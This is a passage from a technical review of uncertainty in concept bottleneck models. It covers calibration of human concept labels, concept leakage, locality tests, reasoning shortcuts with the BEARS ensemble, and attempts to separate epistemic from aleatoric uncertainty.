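One could choose the value by counting how often "probably" answers are right, but CUB doesn't offer a good standard to check them against. The species labels are wrong for many individual photographs, and two sets of labels will often match by chance when most concepts are absent from most birds. By the audit's figures, all labels together match the species labels 82% of the time and the 55% marked "definitely" match 84% of the time, so the rest must match about 80% of the time. By this rough measure, labels marked "definitely" are only slightly more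 accurate than the others.

Collins and colleagues also averaged the soft labels over all the photographs of a species. Intervening with these averages led to much higher accuracy than intervening with one annotator's answers. Training on the averages also made models more robust to individual annotators' uncertain answers. But a species average includes information from dozens of other photographs that a person looking at one bird doesn't have, so the higher accuracy isn't a realistic estimate of what one person's corrections would achieve.

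### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues built a tool called UElic that lets people enter probabilities directly, so that no one has to guess what "probably" means. It shows a photograph, a concept group and all the options. The person selects the plausible options and drags a bar to set the probability of each.

The CUB-S dataset contains 4,984 annotated concept groups from 89 people, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific at a base rate of $9 an hour. Each person labelled all 28 concept groups for two photographs from the CUB test set. Every tested version of the two kinds of model had misclassified about half of the photographs, so CUB-S is deliberately harder than a random sample.

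Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. Average calibration looks better than it should because people correctly gave 0% to many rare options, such as purple. Across all participants, small probabilities tended to be too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues think people saved effort by ignoring less likely options and rounding likely ones up to 100%. The most common uncertain answer was 50%, where the bars started. When several people labelled the same photograph, they often disagreed about difficult concepts such as wing shape.

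These calibration figures depend on labels averaged over each species, so some sensible answers count as miscalibrated. Suppose a species always has a long tail, but leaves hide the tail in the photograph a participant sees. Someone who doesn't know the species could reasonably answer 50%, but that answer would count as underconfident.

Concept embedding models handled the CUB-S answers poorly when Collins and colleagues used them as interventions. Some answers corrected the predicted species, but others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Collins and colleagues also tested an idealised policy that is given the true species and the person's answers in advance, and always selects the most helpful concept next. Under this policy, accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last few answers lowered it. Training on soft labels made from the original CUB marks reduced the damage but did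 not remove it. CBMs did worse than concept embedding models.

The CUB-S experiment changed both the form of the answers and what they described, so the models' low accuracy may not be due to the probabilities alone. The usual CUB models learn what is typical of each species, while the participants described what they saw in one photograph. Even a certain answer, such as "brown" for a female bird, will conflict with what a model learned if it was trained to predict "red" for her species. Rounding the CUB-S answers to yes or no and repeating the interventions would help to separate the two causes. If accuracy stayed low, the probabilities would not be the main problem.

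People also make mistakes. On a synthetic task in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), correcting at most one concept per example raised a CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8% when the corrections were perfect, but only to 88.6% when they came from a fallible expert.

### Whether the doubt comes from the input

Much of this doubt may come from the people and the questionnaire rather than the input. CUB-S provides some evidence for this. The cluster of answers at 50% is probably due to the starting position of the bars. Participants also rarely chose "buff", even for birds that were buff, perhaps because they didn't know the word. A model trained to match such answers would learn the faults of the questionnaire along with any real ambiguity. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Park and colleagues (2026) found that annotation noise reduces a concept model's accuracy and makes interventions less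 effective.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or administrative errors, and recommends fixing the cause. When the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, the paper treats their disagreement as signal.

Defenders of human uncertainty often reply that disagreement doesn't go away with more data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings. This shows that the disagreement wasn't due to having few annotators, but it doesn't rule out a lack of expertise. If half of a crowd doesn't know what "buff" means, a thousand more people from the same crowd will produce the same split.

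Disagreement among experts is therefore better evidence of ambiguity. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often comes from real ambiguity in the concept, and that the distribution of their answers is then the correct training target. This argument is convincing for radiologists who disagree about a faint bone spur, but it applies less well to CUB-S, whose participants came from a general crowdsourcing platform.

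Collins and colleagues argue that, regardless of expertise, forcing people to give a definite answer about a hidden tail may be worse than accepting a poorly calibrated probability. Some calibration errors are also predictable enough to correct. If a person's 90% answers are right only 75% of the time, a system could treat their 90% as 75%. Because calibration varies so much between people, this would require a record of each person's past answers.

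For some concepts, it isn't clear whose doubt a model should match. *What Majority Labels Hide* notes that annotators' beliefs and identities can affect what they consider offensive. Two groups may therefore differ in the share of people who call a post insulting, even when neither group is careless or uninformed. A probability for "contains an insult" has a clear meaning only if the model's designers say which group it refers to.

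For concepts such as tail length, researchers could test the objection by asking annotators again with a glossary, a clearer photograph and reference pictures of long and short tails, or by asking ornithologists. If the disagreement disappears, the change that removed it indicates whether it came from the questionnaire, the photograph or the annotators' lack of knowledge. If experts with a clear photograph still disagree, the word "long" is probably too vague for that tail.

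## Uncertainty about whether the unit means the concept

A model's "long tail" unit can respond to something other than long tails, even when people agree completely about which birds have them. Suppose 90% of the forest photographs in a collection show long-tailed birds, and only 10% of the other photographs do. A unit that detects forests, and outputs 0.9 for a forest and 0.1 for anything else, is perfectly calibrated for "long tail" on that collection. If several predictors learn to detect forests in this way, the interval between their outputs will also be narrow. But for a long-tailed bird over open water, they will all output about 0.1.

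The previous four definitions assume that the unit represents the concept it is named after, whereas the fifth requires checking this first.

### Leakage

When the concept predictor and the class predictor are trained jointly, a concept's predicted value can encode the class. Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common bird species, and its only concept is "long tail", which both species always have. A class predictor that gets only the true concept has to guess, with a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the concept predictor can output 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second. A class predictor with a cut-off of 0.9 then classifies every bird correctly, and concept accuracy is still 100% because both values are above 0.5.

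The concept labels do little to prevent this. Outputting 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 1 adds about 0.11 to the average concept loss but can reduce the class loss by nearly 0.69, so the leak lowers the total loss whenever the concept weight λ is below about 6. The leak also distorts the uncertainty score. The entropy is 0.29 bits for the first species and 0.61 bits for the second, so a user would conclude that the model is less sure about the second species' tails, when the difference only encodes the species.

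Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. To measure the excess, they left some known attributes out of the model's concept list and tested how much the units revealed about them. For a withheld attribute N, true concepts C and unit values Z, the measure is

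[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

This is the share of the uncertainty about N that the units remove beyond what the true concepts already remove. The table gives it for attributes relevant to the class. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image datasets of simple objects. The Minimal CBM is Almudévar and colleagues' own model, here with its strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Excess: network without concepts | Excess: CBM | Excess: Minimal CBM | Class accuracy: CBM | Class accuracy: Minimal CBM |
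|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The low figures for CUB and AwA2 are less reassuring than they look because both datasets label concepts by species. The listed concepts therefore probably nearly determine the withheld ones, leaving little for the units to add. On CUB, the CBM's units contained as much excess information as an ordinary network's.

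The Minimal CBM penalises the squared distance between each unit's raw score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to the score. In the two-species example, both species have the same target. Even if the model kept the values 0.95 and 0.85, their raw scores would be only 1.2 apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would misidentify about 27% of the birds because of the noise.

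The accuracy columns show how much the ordinary CBM depended on the excess. On MPI3D, accuracy also fell to about 24% for two models that pass only yes-or-no concept values to the class predictor (the SCBM and the model by Havasi and colleagues). Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a defect, because the Minimal CBM predicts the concepts almost as well as before and relies less on unlisted information. I think that's right for anyone who wants a true explanation, but it means the concept list was never adequate for the task. The penalty also had very little effect on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the excess completely is still difficult on varied images.

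### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

A unit can contain no excess information and still base its output on the wrong evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this by hiding parts of images. A concept predictor respects locality if it uses only the part of the input that shows the concept, so hiding a bird's head should not change the prediction about its tail. On CUB, they blacked out a region around one body part, with a radius of up to 30% of the image's width, and measured the average change in the concept probabilities. They did the same on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

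| Model and dataset | Change when the relevant part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| ProbCBM, CUB | 0.008 | 0.007 |

On CUB, hiding the relevant part affected predictions hardly more than hiding an unrelated one. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same with the tail blacked out, which Raman and colleagues attribute to the model inferring it from the body or head. CUB's species-level labels encourage this. The difference between hiding relevant and unrelated parts is larger on COCO, whose labels describe the individual picture. ProbCBM's probabilities barely changed, so any warning about a picture like photograph A would have to come from the model's spread, which this test didn't measure.

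Raman and colleagues also searched for the change outside a concept's region that most altered the network's prediction of that concept. They used drawings of squares and triangles in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another, so the networks could not learn to infer one from the other. Such changes could still shift the concept probabilities by at least 0.4 on average in every network they tried, and by almost the full range in the deepest ones. This is weaker evidence about meaning than the masking test, because neural networks are generally vulnerable to such artificial changes. More varied training data helped in a different test, which compared predictions for images that shared one concept but differed in other concepts.

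A model can reasonably estimate a bird's hidden tail from its species, as birdwatchers do. But that estimate can't explain the model's species label, because it already depends on the species.

### Swapping parts between models

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which counts such misalignment as a form of uncertainty, measures it by swapping parts between models. If "long tail" means the same thing in two independently trained CBMs, one model's class predictor should work with the other's concept predictor. If each pair has developed a private code, the swap should fail. For concept predictor b and class predictor a, the measure is

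swap drop = accuracy(a with its own concept predictor) − accuracy(a with b)

On CUB, five jointly trained models averaged 70.7% with their own parts and 70.2% over the 20 possible swaps, a drop of 0.49 points. A second experiment used drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the concept weight λ:

| λ | Class accuracy, own parts | Class accuracy, swapped | Concept values that match the labels |
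|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With little concept supervision, the models still classified almost perfectly, but their concept values were barely more accurate than chance, so class accuracy did not reveal the problem. A private code is less useful when several class predictors have to share it. Training one concept predictor with five class predictors at once, each missing a random fifth of the concept values, raised swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 to 48.6%.

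The swap test can't detect a mistake that all the models share. If every model learned to recognise forests instead of long tails, the swaps would still work perfectly. The small drop on CUB therefore shows that the units have the same meaning across the five models, but all five could have learned what is typical of each species. The paper warns that a unit for "wings" may rely on a blue background, even when it is trained on concept labels, if the two always occur together.

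The paper also scores single images by how far the concept predictors disagree. For a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird, the five concept predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The disagreement was 0.47 nats, out of a possible 0.69, and the model misclassified the bird as a Shiny Cowbird. Unlike the swap test, this score can't show that the predictors disagree about what "grey legs" means, because they may have learned the same meaning and still differ because this bird's legs are hard to judge. That would be the ordinary epistemic uncertainty described in the earlier sections.

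### Meanings that the class labels leave open

Sometimes no amount of training data can determine what a unit means. Researchers have studied this mostly in neuro-symbolic models, which predict concepts with a neural network and then apply a fixed, known rule to get the final label. The training data for these models usually includes the final labels but not labels for the concepts.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A model that calls every pedestrian a red light will always stop when it should. No training example penalizes this mistake, because both concepts lead to the same action. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone later reuses the concepts with a different rule, such as one that lets an ambulance ignore red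 lights.

Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. Write β for the rule, and let α be a relabelling that replaces each combination of concepts c with another. Then α is a shortcut if it changes some combination and

β(α(c)) = β(c), for every c that occurs in the data

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes a theorem that the error on concepts can grow without limit while the error on labels is zero. This can happen when several concept combinations lead to the same label and the network is flexible enough to learn any of them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether exactly one assignment of meanings satisfies the rules. It traces the extra assignments to symmetries, such as two concepts that can be swapped without changing any label.

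van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, show how arbitrary the outcome can be. Their model sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only whether they differ. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 throughout leaves every label unchanged. All 20 training runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped meanings, and they were highly confident in them.

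In a CBM, the class predictor is also learned, so it can adapt to almost any relabelling. Class labels alone therefore constrain the units' meanings even less than they do with a fixed rule. This is why the swapped models did so badly at low λ.

### An ensemble of conflicting meanings

If the data can't decide between two meanings, a model should arguably be unsure between them. Marconato and colleagues' method, BEARS, tries to achieve this without concept labels. It trains several concept predictors, one after another, and averages their probabilities. Each new predictor t is trained to maximise

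log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄) + γ₂ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the new predictor's distribution over concepts, and p̄ is the average distribution across all predictors so far, including the new one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The first term keeps the labels correct, the second pushes the new predictor away from the others, and the third discourages overconfidence.

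Suppose one predictor classifies both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another classifies both as "pedestrian". Both always predict a stop when they should, and both recognise green lights. Averaging their predictions gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each whenever either is in view, but the average is still certain about green lights. It is uncertain only about the concepts that the labels don't distinguish.

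Marconato and colleagues tested this on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, chosen so that the sums determine the meaning of only the digit 0. A standard neuro-symbolic model, DeepProbLog, predicted the sums well but got most of the digits wrong. Its calibration error was 0.69 for the digits and 0.02 for the sums, so its confidence in a sum did not indicate whether it had the digits right. BEARS reduced the error for the digits to 0.37, and its uncertainty was high for every digit except 0. An ordinary ensemble, whose members are not specifically trained to learn conflicting meanings, reduced it only to 0.64, as did a version based on ProbCBM. On real dashcam images, BEARS reduced the calibration error for the concepts from 0.84 to 0.58.

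These are big improvements, but errors of 0.37 and 0.58 are still large. BEARS also doesn't identify which meaning is correct, but it can show where concept labels would help. In an experiment with coloured shapes, requesting labels where BEARS was most uncertain brought concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when requests were random or based on the standard model's own uncertainty.

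The theory behind BEARS assumes that each input fully determines its concepts. This assumption fails for a pedestrian hidden behind a van and for the tail in photograph A. The ensemble may also need as many members as there are possible meanings to reach the ideal uncertainty, although 5 to 10 were enough for the improvements above.

The uncertainty has to cover the concepts jointly. If a single model gave "pedestrian" and "red light" independent probabilities of 0.5, it would assign a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, and so to the car being allowed to go. To get the action right, it has to commit to one meaning. van Krieken and colleagues prove that models that treat concepts as independent can represent this kind of uncertainty only in very limited cases. BEARS avoids the problem by averaging several such models, because the average does not itself treat the concepts as independent.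 One member may stop the car for a pedestrian and another for a red light, but every member stops it.

Van Krieken and colleagues also trained a single network that gives a probability to each pair of digits, using a loss that favours equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the label. On the task with the swapped digits, this reduced the concepts' calibration error from about 55% to 7% and kept label accuracy above 99%. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) derives the same target of equal probabilities for meanings that fit the data equally well. Equal probabilities suit the digit task, where 9 of the 20 ordinary runs found the right meaning.

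But when the labels do determine the meaning, the same training can create unjustified doubt. On a similar task without shortcuts, the network that scored pairs identified only 76% of the digits, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary model with independent concepts. A network that predicted the second digit given the first identified 89%, so the design of the network matters as well as the loss.

### Concepts found in a trained network

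Researchers also look for concepts in networks that weren't trained to predict them. A common method is to collect examples with and without the concept and find a direction in the network's internal space that separates them. The same ambiguity arises here. If all the long-tailed examples are in forests and all the short-tailed ones are over water, a direction for tails, a direction for forests and many mixtures of the two will separate the examples perfectly. An example's score along the chosen direction doesn't reflect the uncertainty about which of these the method found, and neither does an estimate of how much "long tail" affects the network's decisions.

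One remedy, suggested by the results for BEARS, is to fit several directions that all separate the examples but differ as much as possible, then see where they disagree on new inputs. Repeating the fit would probably not be enough, since the ordinary ensemble helped little. The label-free CBM in the masking test is a related case, because it takes its concepts from a language model and matches them to images without human concept labels. Its concept values changed by almost the same amount whether or not the hidden part was relevant.

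### Concept labels and prototypes

Labelling the concepts can help give a unit the intended meaning, but doesn't guarantee it. In the coloured-shape experiment, full supervision brought the concept values into line with the labels and made the parts interchangeable. Marconato and colleagues also accept that concept labels can prevent reasoning shortcuts, and object mainly to the cost. But the CBM that failed the masking test on CUB had concept labels too. Labels rule out an alternative meaning only if it would give different answers on the training images. If a forest is present whenever the label is "long tail", more labels of the same kind won't separate the two, but a few photographs of long-tailed birds over water would.

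A different reply is to make the meaning visible. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build a model that predicts concepts by comparing parts of an image with a limited set of example pictures, called prototypes:

1. A separate program cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait.
2. The model matches each part to the most similar prototypes.
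3. A table lists the concepts that belong to each prototype, and the part takes its concepts from there.
4. The class predictor uses the resulting yes-or-no concept values.

In this model, "red" means "looks like one of the prototypes listed as red", so a person can check the table for mistakes. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, so people see recognisable pictures.

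To test whether corrections to the table help, Colamonaco and colleagues trained on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. Some prototypes then had the wrong digit listed beside them. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their entries raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On CUB, the design predicted concepts and species about as well as a CBM, but on celebrity faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%.

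Cutting out the parts also addresses the locality problem, because pixels outside a part can't affect the concepts predicted from it. On CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues used the whole photograph as a single part, so this doesn't separate the tail from the head or the background. A prototype there is a whole photograph of a bird with "long tail" in its list of concepts. If every such photograph also shows a forest, the person reading the table has to notice that, and can't tell from the photographs alone whether the model is matching the tail or the forest.

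## Can a model's ignorance be told apart from ambiguity in the input?

Even when a "long tail" unit represents long tails, a probability of 0.5 can come from the model's ignorance or from an ambiguous photograph. Many researchers want to separate the two because they require different actions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of the uncertainty matters whenever a system can postpone a decision or collect more data.

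Other researchers doubt that the separation works. Some have found that the usual estimates of ignorance and ambiguity are nearly the same. Others have proved that nobody can separate the two from a model's prediction alone, and some consider the distinction itself incoherent. Researchers on concept models have mainly responded by adding information, training a separate part of the model on how much people disagree.

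### Two scores that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods give a distribution of predictions for each image, so the entropy formula from the first section can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric part (the average entropy of the individual predictions) and an epistemic part (the disagreement between them). The rank correlation between the two parts was 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. If the parts measured different things, the correlations would be lower, because many images would rank high on one part and low on the other.

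Some correlation between a model's ignorance and the input's ambiguity is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this correlation at 0.45 at most, by correlating models' epistemic scores with how much human annotators disagreed. That limit may be too low, because a handful of votes measures disagreement only roughly, and noisy measurement weakens a correlation.

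They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to human disagreement and was the best at detecting artificially corrupted images. However, the method had used the same corruptions in training, and it lost its lead when the corruption became one level more severe. It also couldn't distinguish the network's right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary images. This epistemic score is therefore separate from ambiguity, but it detects little other than strange-looking images.

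*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a theorem that valid estimates of ignorance and ambiguity must correlate on datasets where noise and difficulty occur together, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are bad. A better check is whether the estimate of ignorance, called the epistemic score, is unrelated to the true ambiguity. The paper reports that their correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch, so the result can depend heavily on how the network was trained.

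Part of the problem is that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of the two scores, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose two networks give "long tail" an average probability of 0.95. They disagree most when one gives 1 and the other 0.9. The total uncertainty is then 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 count as aleatoric and 0.05 as epistemic. With twenty networks, nineteen could give 1 and one could give 0, and all 0.29 bits would be epistemic. When a small ensemble's average is confident, the formula therefore always gives a higher score for ambiguity than for ignorance, whatever the photograph shows.

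### The same prediction in two situations

Larger ensembles would fix the arithmetic, but they wouldn't help if the prediction doesn't contain the information in the first place. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that it doesn't. They write about language models that answer questions, but the argument applies equally to a yes-or-no concept. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's prediction. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of p* and epistemic uncertainty as the gap between p* and p, so that the two add up to the expected cross-entropy loss:

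CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

For "has a long tail", take p* to be the share of people who would say yes given a clear view. Photograph C shows a tail that people disagree about, and photograph B shows an obviously long tail on an unfamiliar species. The model gives both a probability of 0.5:

| Photograph | Share who say "long" | Prediction | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: people split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
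| B: everyone agrees | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Any score computed from the 0.5 alone must be the same in both rows, so it must be wrong in at least one. The same problem affects confident predictions. If the model predicts "yes" with probability 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty is zero when 90% of people say yes and 3.3 bits when nobody does. With K possible answers, at least one has a predicted probability of 1/K or less, so the epistemic uncertainty could always be as large as log K.

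Several networks provide more information than one prediction, but Tomov and colleagues show that a large disagreement between them doesn't guarantee high epistemic uncertainty. If one network gives a probability of 1 and another gives 0, their disagreement is one bit, the maximum. But if people split evenly, the average of 0.5 is correct, and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. This result is weaker than the one for a single prediction, because it doesn't show how often networks disagree while their average is correct. By contrast, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) claims that when models output a distribution over probabilities, their uncertainty can be trustworthy locally if they meet a condition stricter than ordinary calibration.

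The proof also shows why simple scores often seem to work. If every question has one right answer, the true entropy is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer). A spread-out prediction must then give the right answer a low probability, so high entropy always means high epistemic uncertainty. Most tests of language models use such questions, and CUB's species-level labels also allow no disagreement. An uncertainty score can therefore do well on CUB even if it cannot handle ambiguity.

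To test the standard methods on questions with several right answers, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They estimated the true probability of each answer from how often it appears in text alongside the question's keywords. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The methods identified epistemic uncertainty barely better than chance.

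But frequency in text is a doubtful standard for the probabilities a model should assign to answers. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" otherwise is always right, yet by this definition it has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 nats. Some of the poor performance may therefore come from using a target that has little to do with whether the model can answer correctly. This doesn't affect the proof, which holds for any true distribution.

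### Whether the two words name two things

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) object to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They point out that researchers use each term for several quantities that can differ. "Aleatoric uncertainty", for example, can mean the uncertainty left after unlimited training data, the spread of the labels in the training data, the spread in the data used for evaluation, or the average entropy of individual networks' predictions.

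After unlimited training on CUB's species-level labels, a model that recognises the species in photograph C would have no uncertainty left about the tail label. The "irreducible" uncertainty is therefore zero if it is defined as what remains after unlimited training. It is one bit if it is defined by annotators' disagreement, because a new group of annotators would still split over the tail.

The standard formula can also be far off when the definition is clear. If every possible bias of a coin is equally plausible, the formula divides the one bit of total uncertainty about the next toss into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Observing enough tosses would remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 is wrong for both coins because it is an average over all the biases that seemed plausible beforehand. Bickford-Smith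 and colleagues likewise interpret correlations between aleatoric and epistemic scores as a sign that the estimates are inaccurate when data are limited.

Their alternative starts with a decision and the cost of getting it wrong. They define uncertainty, h, as the expected cost of the best available action. This gives the variance p(1 − p) if the cost is squared error and the entropy H(p) if it is logarithmic loss. They then ask how much h would fall after m new observations, collected in a specified way:

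expected reduction = h(now) − E[h(after m new observations)]

A user can calculate this separately for a second photograph, a hundred training images or five more annotators, and choose the most useful. This meets most of the practical needs behind the split without sorting all uncertainty into two kinds. But the new observations don't exist yet, so the calculation usually relies on the model to simulate them, and the simulation is likely to be poor for an unfamiliar bird like the one in photograph B. Bickford-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such approximation errors can be large.

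They also found that the disagreement score worked better than plain entropy for choosing which training examples to label, even in cases where entropy was the better estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove. A score can therefore be useful for a task without measuring epistemic uncertainty well.

### Separate heads and separate labels

None of these objections rules out using information from outside the model's predictions. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, do this with a concept bottleneck model for text. (An earlier version had the title *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models*.) Their model shares the idea of a separate aleatoric head with CREDENCE, but replaces its group of concept predictors with a single one and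 adds a separate head for epistemic uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turns the text into 768 numbers.
2. Three learned projections each reduce these to 384 numbers, one set for each of three heads. A penalty encourages the projections for the two uncertainty heads to use different directions.
3. The concept head predicts the concepts, and the class predictor uses only these predictions.
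4. The aleatoric head learns to match the entropy of the annotators' votes on each concept.
5. The epistemic head learns to match the size of the concept head's error, |p − c|, where c is the concept label.

The two uncertainty heads have separate parameters and separate losses. Each loss is an average over the concepts:

L_ale = average of (σ_ale − H[votes])²

L_epi = average of (σ_epi − φ(|p − c|))² + a small penalty on the size of the credal set

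Here σ_ale and σ_epi are the heads' outputs, and φ keeps the error within a fixed range.

Suppose five annotators label a review's opinion of the service as negative, unknown or positive. None choose negative, three choose unknown and two choose positive, so the shares are (0, 0.6, 0.4). The entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67 nats

and this is the aleatoric head's target. If all five had chosen "unknown", the target would be zero, which avoids the problem with counting "unknown" answers in the CREDENCE experiments. But entropy ignores what the options mean. Three votes for "positive" and two for "negative" also give 0.67, although those annotators contradict each other directly.

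The proof by Tomov and colleagues does not apply to this design, because neither uncertainty score is a function of the prediction. Two reviews can have the same concept probability of 0.5 and still get different scores from the aleatoric head, which has learned from the votes what kinds of text people disagree about.

### What the gradient theorem proves

Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient of the total loss, which measures how the loss changes with that parameter. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues prove that the epistemic head's parameters get gradients only from the epistemic loss, and the aleatoric head's only from the aleatoric loss. They prove this by checking which parameters each part of the loss contains. The language model is frozen, so the heads can't influence each other through it. The epistemic loss also treats the concept head's error as a fixed number,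 so training can't change the concept predictions to make their errors easier to match.

The theorem therefore guarantees that training one head doesn't disturb the other, but not that their outputs will carry different information. If two networks were trained separately to predict tomorrow's temperature, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, no gradient would pass between them, yet their outputs would be almost perfectly correlated. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show whether the scores have their intended meanings.

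The two targets overlap, because the epistemic target can rise with ambiguity even when the model has nothing left to learn. Suppose three of five annotators call a review positive about the service, and the concept head matches the votes exactly by giving "positive" a probability of 0.6. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero by the definition of Tomov and colleagues. But if the label is the majority answer, "positive", the error is 0.4, and the epistemic head learns to give such reviews a high score. If all five annotators agreed, a concept head that matched the votes would have no error.

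Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues also argue that the two scores should become uncorrelated as training proceeds. They assume that errors and disagreement are already roughly uncorrelated in the data. Their proof also subtracts the ambiguity from the error, a step missing from the training loss they print.

### Where the low correlation comes from

The main experiments add a loss term that penalises the squared correlation between the two scores. This penalty sends gradients to both heads, so the theorem doesn't hold for the models with the best results. The table shows rank correlations on the CEBaB restaurant reviews. The row without the penalty is the default run, and the correlation between the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 when other settings varied.

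| Model | Between the two scores | Epistemic score and errors | Aleatoric score and disagreement | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 82.1% |
| Separate heads, with penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 82.3% |
| Separate heads, no penalty | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.23) | 0.02 | 0.36 | 58.6% |

With the penalty, the correlation between the scores was 0.05 to 0.08 on all five datasets. It was 0.75 to 0.84 for methods that computed both scores from one prediction, and 0.58 to 0.63 for two earlier credal methods. But the penalty directly lowers the correlation during training, and the rule for when to stop training also depended on the correlation on validation data, so the low correlation is mainly evidence that a network can learn to produce two uncorrelated numbers.

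The runs without the penalty are a better test of the design. The correlation was still low in those runs, but the epistemic score was also almost unrelated to the model's errors. Random numbers would have a low correlation with ambiguity too, so this result isn't evidence that the model has separated ignorance from ambiguity. The last two rows also don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Class accuracy is almost 24 points lower without it, although it acts only on the uncertainty heads, so something else about the training must have differed.

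Another experiment suggests that separate heads and losses aren't enough to separate the two scores. When Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues removed both the penalty and the projections on MAQA\*, the correlation between the scores rose from 0.07 to 0.85. They conclude that the projections matter, but they removed the two components together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Separation also weakened the aleatoric score's correlation with true ambiguity, which was 0.91 in the stripped-down model and only 0.45 in the full one.

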